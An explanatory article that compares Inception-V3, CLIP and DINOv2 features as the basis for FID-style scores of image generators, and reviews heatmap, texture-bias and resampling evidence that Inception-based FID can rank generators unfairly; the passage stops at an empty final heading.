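# Why Inception-V3 features can give unfair comparisons of image generators, and the case for CLIP and DINOv2

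## How image generators are scored with a pretrained network

An image generator is a program that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. Researchers usually use a score to judge whether a new generator improves on the last. The most common score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones. A neural network called Inception-V3, built in 2015 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, first turns each picture into a list of numbers, and FID then compares the two sets of lists. Several groups have since found that using Inception-V3 favours some generators for reasons that people cannot see in the pictures, and have proposed other networks instead, chiefly CLIP and DINOv2.

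Most generators in this literature are either generative adversarial networks (GANs) or diffusion models. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) describes a GAN as two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into pictures, the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise added to real pictures. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Some recent generators are instead autoregressive, meaning they build a picture piece by piece and predict each piece from those before it.

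A good generator needs both fidelity and diversity. Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, defines fidelity as how realistic a generated picture is, and diversity as how well the generated pictures capture the variation in the real ones. A face generator that produced the same flawless portrait every time would have high fidelity but almost no diversity. One that covered every age, pose and hairstyle but smeared the eyes would have low fidelity despite its diversity.

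The obvious way to check fidelity is to ask people. Salimans and colleagues did this through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and found that the results depended on the task setup and the annotators' motivation. Feedback on their mistakes made annotators better at spotting flaws, so the same generator looked worse. Comparing pixels takes little computation but is close to useless, since two photographs of the same dog taken half a step apart differ at nearly every pixel.

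Nearly all automatic scores work in two steps. A pretrained network, called the encoder or feature extractor, turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features. A formula then measures the distance between the features of the generated pictures and those of a reference set of real ones. *TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new score aimed at texture, still describes this as the standard approach. One can change either step without changing the other, so a flawed score may be due to the encoder, the distance formula or both.

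### The encoders

All four encoders relevant here were built for purposes other than judging image generators. The features each one extracts from an image depend on the task it was trained on.

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced **Inception-V3**, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Its input is a picture of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or about 268,000 numbers. The layers reduce this to an 8 by 8 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell, and averaging over the grid leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole picture. A final layer converts those into scores for the 1,000 classes. Evaluation normally uses the 2,048 numbers, called features, and discards the class scores. Only one layer separates the features from the class scores, and training did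 not reward keeping information that doesn't help choose among ImageNet's labels.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained **CLIP** on pictures and their captions, using one network for pictures and another for text. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pictures with their captions. It pulled the features of each picture towards those of its own caption and pushed the features apart in the roughly 1.07 billion wrong pairings in the batch. The picture network did not start from ImageNet weights, and what it could learn was not limited by a fixed list of classes. Scoring generators with CLIP requires only the picture network.

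**SwAV** (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020, *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*) trains a network without labels or captions. It makes several altered versions of each photograph, for instance by cropping it in different places, and assigns each version to clusters that form during training. The network learns to predict one version's assignment from another version's features. The method spreads the pictures in a batch evenly over the clusters, because otherwise the network could solve the task by giving every picture the same assignment.

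The photographs still came from ImageNet, and the features retain much of the information about its classes even when training uses no labels. A simple linear classifier that Caron and colleagues trained on SwAV's features identified the correct ImageNet class for 75.3% of pictures, compared with 76.5% for a network of the same design trained with the labels. Borji describes an early proposal by Morozov and colleagues to score GANs using features learned without labels when the pictures do not resemble ImageNet.

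**DINOv2** also learned from pictures alone, though from a much larger collection that includes ImageNet. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network when the two receive different crops of the same picture, which encourages features that describe the whole picture. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights, so the training needs no outside source of answers. The student must also match the teacher's output for patches of the picture that only the teacher can see, which encourages features that describe the picture's parts.

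Oquab and colleagues avoid training on captions because a caption only approximates what is in a picture, so a network that learns from captions may miss fine visual detail. If they are right, scoring image generators with CLIP removes the reliance on ImageNet's labels but can overlook details that people seldom describe.

### From features to a score

The oldest score still in common use is the Inception Score, which Salimans and colleagues introduced in 2016. It departs from the two-step pattern, because it uses the classifier's final output and no real pictures at all:

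$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right)$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the probabilities that the Inception network gives to the 1,000 classes for one generated picture $x$, and $p(y)$ is the average of these over all generated pictures. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A higher score is better. The score ranges from 1, when every picture gets the same probabilities, to 1,000, when the network assigns each picture to a single class with certainty and the pictures cover all classes evenly.

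A generator can do well on this score without resembling the real pictures. Borji notes that a model which memorises one example per ImageNet class gets a high score. Real pictures can also score poorly. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) computed a score of 2.36 for real photographs of bedrooms and 2.40 for a GAN with a very poor FID of about 293.

FID brought the real pictures in. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, defined it in a paper that was mainly about how to train GANs:

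$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated. Each $\mu$ is a list of 2,048 averages, one for each Inception feature, taken over one set of pictures. The first term is the squared distance between the two lists. Each $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, a 2,048 by 2,048 table that shows how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term is zero when the two covariance matrices are equal and grows as they differ. A lower score is better, and a score of 0 means that the means and covariances match exactly.

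With a single feature the formula shrinks to

$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Suppose the real pictures have a spread of 1 and a generator gets the average right but produces only half the spread. Its score is $(1-0.5)^2=0.25$, even if every picture looks perfect. This is how a lack of diversity enters FID.

*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) explains the more general idea behind the formula. The squared Fréchet distance between two distributions is the smallest average squared distance that can be achieved by pairing the points of one with the points of the other. FID is named after the Fréchet distance but reports its square. The best pairing is hard to find in general, but for two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions the smallest average is exactly the expression above. Heusel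 and colleagues reasoned that two distributions are the same when a rich enough family of averages agrees for both. They kept only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons", and assumed a Gaussian because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond a given mean and covariance. Inception features are not actually Gaussian. The same formula works on any encoder's features, and the resulting scores have names such as FD-CLIP and FD-DINOv2.

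Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, dispenses with the bell shape. Bińkowski and colleagues credit it to Gretton and colleagues (2012), and it began as part of a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. It needs a kernel, a function $k$ that says how similar two lists of features are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

In this formula, $x$ and $x'$ are the features of two real pictures drawn at random, and $y$ and $y'$ are the features of two generated ones. The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets follow the same distribution, pictures are on average as similar across the sets as within them, so the result is zero.

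The kernel decides which differences count. Multiplying the two lists together feature by feature and adding up the products gives a kernel for which MMD reduces to the distance between the means. Bińkowski and colleagues chose a cubic one,

$$k(x,y)=\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,x^{\top}y+1\right)^3$$

with $d$ the number of features, which also compares the variance and the lopsidedness of the two sets. The squared MMD with this kernel on Inception features is the Kernel Inception Distance, KID. Jayasumana and colleagues changed both steps in 2024. Their score, CMMD, applies MMD to CLIP features with the Gaussian kernel

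$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\right)$$

in which $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. They fix it at 10 and multiply the result by 1,000 to make it readable. With a kernel of this type MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

All of these scores combine fidelity and diversity into one number, so they can hide which of the two a generator lacks. In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) trained two GANs on handwritten digits. The two GANs had similar FIDs, 32 and 29, but one drew convincing digits and left out some of the ten, while the other appeared to cover all ten but drew them badly. FID is symmetric, so a generator that misses half of the real variety can get the same score as one that adds an equal amount of material that does not belong.

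Their remedy borrows two terms from the study of search engines. Precision is the share of the generated distribution that the real one could have produced, and recall is the share of the real distribution that the generator could have produced. Formally, a generated distribution $Q$ has precision $\alpha$ at recall $\beta$ with respect to a real distribution $P$ if both contain a common part $\mu$:

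$$P=\beta\mu+(1-\beta)\nu_P,\qquad Q=\alpha\mu+(1-\alpha)\nu_Q$$

The remainder $\nu_P$ is the part of the real distribution that the generator fails to produce, and $\nu_Q$ is the part of the generator's output that doesn't match the real distribution. Several pairs of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ usually satisfy the definition, so the result is a curve.

The version in general use yields just two numbers. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, draw a sphere around the features of every real picture, wide enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour among the real pictures. Together the spheres mark out the region of realistic pictures. Write $f(\phi,\Phi)=1$ if the point $\phi$ falls inside at least one sphere around the points of the set $\Phi$, and 0 otherwise. Then

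$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|\Phi_g|}\sum_{\phi\in\Phi_g}f(\phi,\Phi_r),\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{1}{|\Phi_r|}\sum_{\phi\in\Phi_r}f(\phi,\Phi_g)$$

Precision is the fraction of generated pictures whose features fall among those of the real pictures, and recall is the fraction of real pictures whose features fall among those of the generated ones. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared four versions of a face generator, FID rated two of them almost equal, even though one made good faces with limited variety and practically every face from the other was broken. Precision was higher for the one that made good faces.

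*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) replaced precision and recall with two related measures, density and coverage. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) showed that several of these variants correspond to the end points of curves like those of Sajjadi and colleagues. All of them still depend on an encoder to determine which pictures are neighbours. The 2019 version used VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, and gave very similar results with Inception-V3. This is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't test an encoder with a different kind of training.

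### How FID became the standard

FID gained acceptance by outperforming the Inception Score on a simple test. Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of celebrities by increasing amounts. They added two kinds of noise, blurred the pictures, covered parts with black rectangles, swirled parts, and replaced a growing share of the portraits with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily as each type of damage increased. The Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, improved as the damage increased.

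Convenience also helped make FID popular. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues criticize FID in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), but they credit it with reasonable agreement with human judgments of fidelity, a simple idea and fast computation. In 2024, Jayasumana and colleagues called it the de facto standard for text-to-image generators. Researchers keep reporting FID out of habit, and because they need it to compare new generators with old ones.

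FID still appears to be the most reported score in 2026, judging from comparisons across papers. Xu and colleagues evaluate twelve generator configurations from 2019 to 2026. They took an FID for each one from its developers' own paper, and their comparison has no such figures for any other score.

The same comparison shows that a generator's rank can depend heavily on the metric. RAR-XXL, an autoregressive generator from 2025, has the lowest FID. Xu and colleagues measured it at 1.482, slightly better than the 1.491 they measured between two separate sets of real photographs. CMMD ranks it eleventh of the twelve generators. The encoder may not be the only cause of this drop, because CMMD also uses a different distance. KID, which keeps the Inception features and changes only the distance, already ranks RAR-XXL sixth. The scores alone don't establish which ranking is right.

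### What makes a comparison unfair

A made-up example isolates the effect of the encoder. Suppose portraits differ only in face shape and in how much of a seat belt is visible. The example uses seat belts because ImageNet has a class for them but none for faces. The two features are independent, and each has a spread of 1 in the real portraits and in those from both generators.

Generator P gets the average for seat belts exactly right, but its average for face shape is off by 2 (for example, its faces are much too long). Generator Q gets the average for face shape exactly right, but its average for seat belts is off by 1. Because all the spreads are equal, the covariance term of the Fréchet formula is zero, leaving only the squared gaps between the means. An encoder whose features respond only to seat belts gives P a score of $0^2=0$ and Q a score of $1^2=1$. An encoder that responds to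 both gives P a score of $2^2+0^2=4$ and Q a score of $0^2+1^2=1$.

| Generator | Error in face shape | Error in seat belts | Score, seat belts only | Score, both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the seat-belt encoder, P gets a perfect score and beats Q, although P's faces are badly wrong. Q wins when the same pictures are scored with the same formula but the fuller encoder. A comparison is unfair in this sense when the ranking is decided by what the encoder misses rather than by the pictures.

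An encoder that responds too weakly to face shape produces the same reversal as one that doesn't respond to it at all. If the response is a fraction $w$ of full strength, the gap for P shrinks from 2 to $2w$ and its score becomes $4w^2$. P then ranks ahead of Q whenever $w$ is below one half.

Changing the distance does not help in judging P either. P's seat belts follow the real distribution exactly, so MMD on the seat-belt feature is also zero, and no formula that uses only that feature can recover what the encoder left out. Changing the distance can fix other problems, such as a false assumption about the shape of the distribution.

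A blind spot does not always make a comparison unfair. If P and Q made the same mistake with faces, a seat-belt encoder would miss it in both and could still rank them correctly. The comparison becomes unfair when the generators differ in features the encoder misses, or when one happens to match the real pictures in features that the encoder registers but people hardly notice. For the same reason, scores that are too low by the same amount for every generator may be misleading about quality without being unfair.

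The example also assumes that a face off by 2 matters more than a seat belt off by 1. Most people would agree, but the arithmetic doesn't show this. An encoder that responds to both features still gives each a weight, and equal weights are also a choice. Showing that a real comparison is unfair therefore requires evidence about what the encoder responds to and separate evidence about what people see.

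## What the Inception features respond to in a picture

### One layer away from the class scores

The one layer between a picture's features $f$ and its class scores $z$, known as logits, has a simple form:

$$z=Wf+b$$

$W$ is a fixed table of weights and $b$ a fixed list of constants. An affine transformation like this only takes weighted sums, so the earlier layers must already have mostly separated seat belts from bow ties. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2022) argue that the features therefore correspond almost directly to ImageNet classes.

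The algebra supports only half of this. The logits have mean $W\mu+b$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^{\top}$, so two sets of pictures whose features have the same mean and covariance also have logits with the same mean and covariance. The converse does not follow, because $W$ maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, and the features can therefore change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any class score. Two sets could differ only in those directions and have a high FID even though their class scores matched.

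In practice this seems to matter little. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed FID from the features and from the logits for snapshots of StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, taken at different points in its training. The two scores correlated almost perfectly. They caution that this result is only a guide and may not hold for other GANs or training setups. A generator also improves so much during training that many reasonable scores would correlate across snapshots. Their resampling experiments are better evidence, because choosing generated pictures by their logits lowered FID nearly as much as choosing them by their features.

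Averaging over the 8 by 8 grid also removes most of the information about where things are. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues point out that the feature spaces known to match human perception have about six million numbers per picture, partly because they record position. The Fréchet formula could not use such features directly because their covariance matrix would have 36 trillion entries, far more than 50,000 pictures could determine.

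### Heatmaps of FID on faces and cats

Grad-CAM is an established technique for highlighting the parts of a picture that contribute most to a classifier's decision. Adapting it to FID takes some care, because a single picture has no FID of its own. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first compute the mean and covariance of 50,000 real and 49,999 generated pictures and hold these fixed. They then add one more generated picture, with features $f$, which changes the generated mean to

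$$\mu_g'=\frac{N-1}{N}\,\mu_g+\frac{1}{N}\,f,\qquad N=50{,}000$$

The covariance changes in a similar way, and the new statistics give a new FID. The next step is to ask how much this FID would change if the numbers in the picture's 8 by 8 grid changed slightly. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid. The importance of feature $k$ is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FID}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|^2$$

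and the heatmap is the weighted sum $\sum_k\alpha_kA^k$, enlarged to the size of the picture. Squaring the gradient means that a feature counts whether a change in it would raise or lower FID.

Each feature is the average of its 64 cells, so its gradient is the same in every cell. The gradient determines how much the feature counts, and the feature's activations determine where it appears on the map. Bright areas are where influential features respond strongly.

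Kynkäänniemi and colleagues applied the method to StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs. The brightest areas of the maps usually lay outside the face, on whatever object Inception ranked first among its 1,000 classes, such as a seat belt or an oboe, even though the maps were computed without the class predictions. Inception has no class for faces, so a portrait inevitably activates other classes that fit it poorly. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call these fringe classes, and in FFHQ they are mostly accessories.

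Averaged over 50,000 generated portraits, FID was also most sensitive to areas outside the face. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues averaged over only the portraits classified as "bow tie" or "mortarboard", the most sensitive area moved to where that object normally appears. To get a low FID on FFHQ, a generator therefore has to match how often such objects appear in the real portraits, or at least how often Inception detects them.

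ImageNet has several classes of cat, and on LSUN Cat, a collection of cat photographs, the maps centred much more on the animals. Some background objects, including washbasins, still registered. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which van Steenkiste and colleagues found that FID focuses on only one object in a picture with several prominent ones, and attributed this to Inception's training on one label per picture.

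To check the maps, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used each picture's heatmap to split its pixels into a more important half and a less important half. They then added random noise to only one half. FID rose more when the noise was in the important half, as it should if the maps are right.

A dark face on the map could mean that Inception barely responds to faces, or that StyleGAN2 reproduces the face features well on average. The second is possible because FID's gradient is zero when the real and generated statistics match, so features that already match tend to get little weight. Noise disturbs features that previously matched, so the weaker response to noise in the dark areas favours the first explanation. Ordinary Grad-CAM maps, which do not use FID, also highlighted similar regions.

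Even an accurate heatmap does not prove that a ranking is wrong, because it cannot show whether two generators differ in what the encoder misses. If generators that draw good faces usually draw good seat belts too, FID could rank them correctly by their seat belts. A heatmap also does not show which combinations of features determine the score.

### The same maps for other encoders

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to seven other encoders: SwAV, CLIP, DINOv2, ConvNeXt, SimCLRv2, MAE and data2vec. ConvNeXt is a more recent classifier than Inception. SimCLRv2 learns to give similar features to altered versions of the same picture. MAE and data2vec learn by predicting hidden parts of a picture, with MAE predicting their pixels and data2vec their features.

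| Encoder | Training material | Main focus of the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | The object of the top predicted class |
| ConvNeXt | Larger ImageNet, about 22,000 classes | Similar to Inception-V3 |
| SwAV | ImageNet pictures without labels | Strong overlap with the classifiers |
| SimCLRv2 | ImageNet pictures without labels | Often misses important parts |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | A few main objects, such as eyes, lips or beds |
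| DINOv2 | 142 million pictures without labels | Overall structure as well as important objects |
| MAE, data2vec | ImageNet pictures without labels | Textures and shapes across the whole picture |

Inception's focus was narrow even on familiar material. In bedroom pictures its maps picked out a single object, and even on ImageNet they did not cover the whole scene. ConvNeXt, which has a newer design and was trained on many more classes, behaved similarly, so neither change fixed the problem. Removing the labels was not enough either, since SwAV was trained without them and had the same problem. SwAV and MAE learned from the same ImageNet photographs but produced very different maps, which suggests that the training task matters a good deal, although their designs also differ. MAE, like CLIP and DINOv2, is a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant patches of an image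 at every layer, and Stein and colleagues found that the transformers' maps were generally broader.

Stein and colleagues presume that CLIP's narrow focus comes from the captions it was trained on. They prefer DINOv2 because it responds to the important objects without ignoring the rest of the picture.

That preference rests partly on inspecting pictures by eye, and several of their choices affect how the maps look. They took CLIP's map from the twelfth of its 24 blocks and DINOv2's from the last block, so part of the contrast may come from depth. They reversed the sign of the maps for four encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, because the result seemed to fit the pictures better. For the extra examples in their appendix, they replaced the generated set with real pictures, which removes the influence of any one generator's faults but leaves only tiny differences to measure.

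Two numerical tests gave more mixed results. The first used a dataset in which people had judged which of two distorted image patches looked closer to the original. Distances measured with MAE and data2vec features agreed best with those judgments, and distances measured with SimCLRv2 features agreed worst. An encoder that agrees well with these judgments may not be good for scoring generators, because some of the distortions, such as small shifts, don't change a picture's content.

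In the second test, Stein and colleagues used each encoder to estimate how varied the pictures in each ImageNet class are. MAE and data2vec gave results close to those from raw pixels. CLIP, DINOv2, SwAV and ConvNeXt gave results closer to Inception's, which suggests that their features group pictures more by the objects in them. By this measure, DINOv2 is more like Inception than the heatmaps suggest.

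### Texture and shape

Another reason to doubt the Inception features is that ImageNet classifiers may rely on texture where people rely on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made this idea prominent in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which gives one picture the surface pattern of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, rated "Indian elephant" the most probable label for that picture.

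Geirhos and colleagues showed 1,280 such pictures to people and to four classifiers. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, shape made up 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 31.2% for GoogLeNet, an earlier member of the Inception family. The same network design can favor shape after different training. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, its share of shape answers rose to 81%.

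*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) traced much of the bias towards texture to how training alters the pictures. They are usually cropped at random, which often cuts off an object's outline but leaves its texture. Inception-ResNet v2, a later relative of Inception-V3, gave shape answers 23.1% of the time when trained on random crops and 27.9% when trained on only the centre of each picture. For ResNet-50, larger crops, longer training and added blur, noise and colour changes raised the figure from 19.5% to 62.2%.

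Labels had a smaller effect. ResNet-50 gave 37.0% shape answers when trained without labels by the SimCLR method, and 40.4% when trained with labels and the same picture alterations. Hermann and colleagues had to train an ImageNet classifier on the label-free network's features to get answers from it.

These percentages describe a network's final answers, whereas FID uses the features one layer earlier. Hermann and colleagues tested how much shape information the inner layers of ResNet-50 retain. Using the features just before the network averages over its grid, a simple classifier could identify the shape category of a mixed picture 66.2% of the time and the texture category 80.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. Shape accuracy fell after the averaging, a step that Inception-V3 also has. A network can therefore favour texture in its answers and still have shape information in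 its features.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the "texture" in the mixed pictures also included colours and pieces of outline, and that its signal was stronger because it covered the background as well as the object. The people in the 2018 experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

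Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture, or cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3 by 3 grid disrupts the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as the parts of an object. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

| Viewer | Texture smoothed | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle |
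|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

The performance of ResNet-50 with basic training dropped far more when local shapes were broken than when texture was missing. CLIP came closest to people overall. Burgert and colleagues did not test Inception-V3 or DINOv2. The two accounts differ on whether the important local detail is texture or small shapes, but in both, a conventionally trained ImageNet classifier depends on that detail more than people do.

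The task in all of these experiments is to name an object, which is different from judging whether a picture looks real. People could still name almost everything after the 3 by 3 shuffle, but nobody would mistake a shuffled picture for an ordinary photograph. The texture research therefore makes blind spots in FID plausible but does not measure them. A more direct test is to damage pictures in controlled ways and recompute FID.

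### Pictures that Inception has already seen

A separate problem arises when a generator is trained on ImageNet. FID normally uses the generator's training pictures as the reference set, and Inception-V3 was trained on those same pictures with their correct labels.

A different score provides evidence that this matters. In *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023) place a bell-shaped distribution around the features of each generated picture and adjust the widths using training pictures. They then measure how well the combined distribution predicts real pictures held out from training. Lower scores are better, and an ideal generator scores 0. They set this zero point by splitting the training set in two and treating one half as the output of an ideal generator.

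Jiralerspong and colleagues tested six ImageNet generators. With Inception features, four of them scored below zero, with the lowest at −0.92. Taken literally, a score below zero means that a generator's pictures predicted unseen photographs better than real training photographs did. With DINOv2 features, all six scored above zero, between 1.98 and 11.55. The researchers suggest that Inception produces noticeably different features for pictures it trained on, which makes the training photographs a poor substitute for new ones.

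Their other results fit this explanation. On FFHQ and on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, no generator scored below zero even with Inception features, and Inception did not train on either collection. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but researchers could test it directly by training a new Inception network on half of ImageNet and comparing its features for the two halves. DINOv2 also trained on ImageNet pictures, so exposure alone may not produce the effect, which may depend on training with labels.

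If the hypothesis is correct, even a generator that made flawless new pictures would produce features that differ from those of the ImageNet reference set, because Inception's training left traces in the reference features. A generator could lower its FID by reproducing those traces, without making better pictures.

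## Lowering FID by choosing which pictures to count

Heatmaps show where the influential features respond, but not how much FID can change without the pictures getting better. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured this in 2022 by freezing a generator and changing only which of its pictures counted towards the score. FID could therefore improve only through the selection, which could favour either better pictures or pictures that happen to suit Inception-V3.

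They use the term "perceptual null space" for the operations that change FID without perceptibly changing the pictures. They estimate its size experimentally.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained a StyleGAN2 on each of five collections: FFHQ portraits, LSUN photographs of cats, cars and places, and AFHQ-v2 Dog, a small set of dog close-ups. ImageNet has many dog classes and several car classes, so its classes fit the animals and cars better than the portraits.

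### Matching the most probable class

The simplest experiment used only each picture's Top-1 class, the class to which Inception assigns the highest probability. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues counted how many of 50,000 real pictures fell into each of the 1,000 classes. They then sorted generated pictures into the same classes, discarding any picture whose class had already reached the real count. This left 50,000 different generated pictures with the same class counts as the real ones.

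FID fell by about a tenth. A real improvement should also appear with other encoders, so they also computed the Fréchet distance on features from ResNet-50, SwAV and CLIP. The selection still relied on Inception's predictions. Raw scores from different encoders are not comparable, so the table gives percentage falls for the other three.

| Collection | FID before | FID after | Fall in FID | Fall with ResNet-50 | Fall with SwAV | Fall with CLIP |
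|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 5.30 | 4.70 | 11.3% | 8.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| LSUN Cat | 8.25 | 7.37 | 10.7% | 8.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| LSUN Car | 5.65 | 5.17 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| LSUN Places | 12.96 | 11.76 | 9.3% | 10.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| AFHQ-v2 Dog | 10.25 | 9.39 | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 2.1% |

The score fell about as much as FID did on portraits, cats and places when it was computed with ResNet-50, which was also trained on ImageNet's labels. The score barely changed with SwAV, which was trained on the photographs without the labels. The effect therefore seems to depend more on training with the labels than on exposure to the photographs.

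Matching the class counts could still be a small improvement. If StyleGAN2 generates too few bow ties, a selection with the right number resembles the real portraits more closely. However, the Top-1 class may not match anything in the picture, and probably few of the portraits that Inception labels "oboe" contain one. CLIP's features also capture objects, so FD-CLIP should have improved noticeably if the selection had corrected the accessories.

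A 10% change in FID is too small for people to confirm or rule out by looking at samples, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues looked for a selection of images that would lower FID much further.

### Fitting a weight to every picture

They generated 250,000 candidate pictures, five times as many as FID needs, and gave each candidate $i$ a weight $w_i$. They then searched for the weights that minimise

$$\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g(w)\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g(w)-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g(w))^{1/2}\right)$$

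This is the ordinary FID formula, except that the mean and covariance of the generated features $f_i$ are now weighted:

$$\mu_g(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \Sigma_g(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i-\mu_g(w))(f_i-\mu_g(w))^{\top}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A negative weight would make no sense, so they wrote each weight as $w_i=e^{v_i}$, which is always positive, and adjusted the $v_i$ instead. Every $v_i$ starts at zero, which gives all pictures the same weight. Gradient descent then changes the $v_i$ in small steps to lower the FID. A run took about 100,000 steps and 48 hours on one graphics processor, with most of that time spent computing the matrix square root.

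The finished weights become probabilities,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues drew 50,000 pictures with these probabilities and computed FID on the draw. They drew with replacement, so the same picture could appear more than once.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that Inception labels 8% of the real portraits "bow tie" but only 4% (10,000) of the 250,000 candidates. Giving each of those 10,000 a weight of 2.09 and every other candidate a weight of 1 raises their share to $20{,}900/260{,}900$, or 8%. The frequency now matches that of the real portraits, although none of the candidate images has changed. The actual optimisation makes adjustments like this for 2,048 features and all their pairs at once.

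| Collection | FID before | FID after | Fall in FID | Fall with ResNet-50 | Fall with SwAV | Fall with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 5.30 | 1.78 | 66.4% | 37.0% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| LSUN Cat | 8.25 | 3.05 | 63.0% | 41.8% | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| LSUN Car | 5.65 | 2.11 | 62.7% | 33.1% | 10.0% | 5.4% |
| LSUN Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | 72.3% | 38.5% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| AFHQ-v2 Dog | 10.25 | 5.92 | 42.2% | 17.1% | 5.8% | 4.9% |

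FID probably improved least for the dogs because there were only 25,000 candidates to match to 4,678 real pictures. Fitting the weights to the class scores instead of the features lowered FID on the portraits to 2.22.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues point out that a 60% improvement in FID would normally count as a breakthrough and should be visible to anyone looking at the pictures. They saw no clear difference between random samples taken before and after the resampling. They also compared the tenth of the portraits with the largest weights to the tenth with the smallest. Both groups mixed realistic faces with visibly flawed ones in roughly equal proportions, so the weights had not simply removed the failures. The researchers inspected the images themselves and did not run a rating study, but a quality difference as large as the fall in FID would have been hard to miss.

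Resampling is a mild form of attack, because it counts only pictures that the generator produced. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also froze a generator but altered its output. It added a single learned pattern of noise to every picture, which lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. The noise was plainly visible and made the pictures noticeably worse, so this attack goes beyond the perceptual null space.

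### How many classes matter

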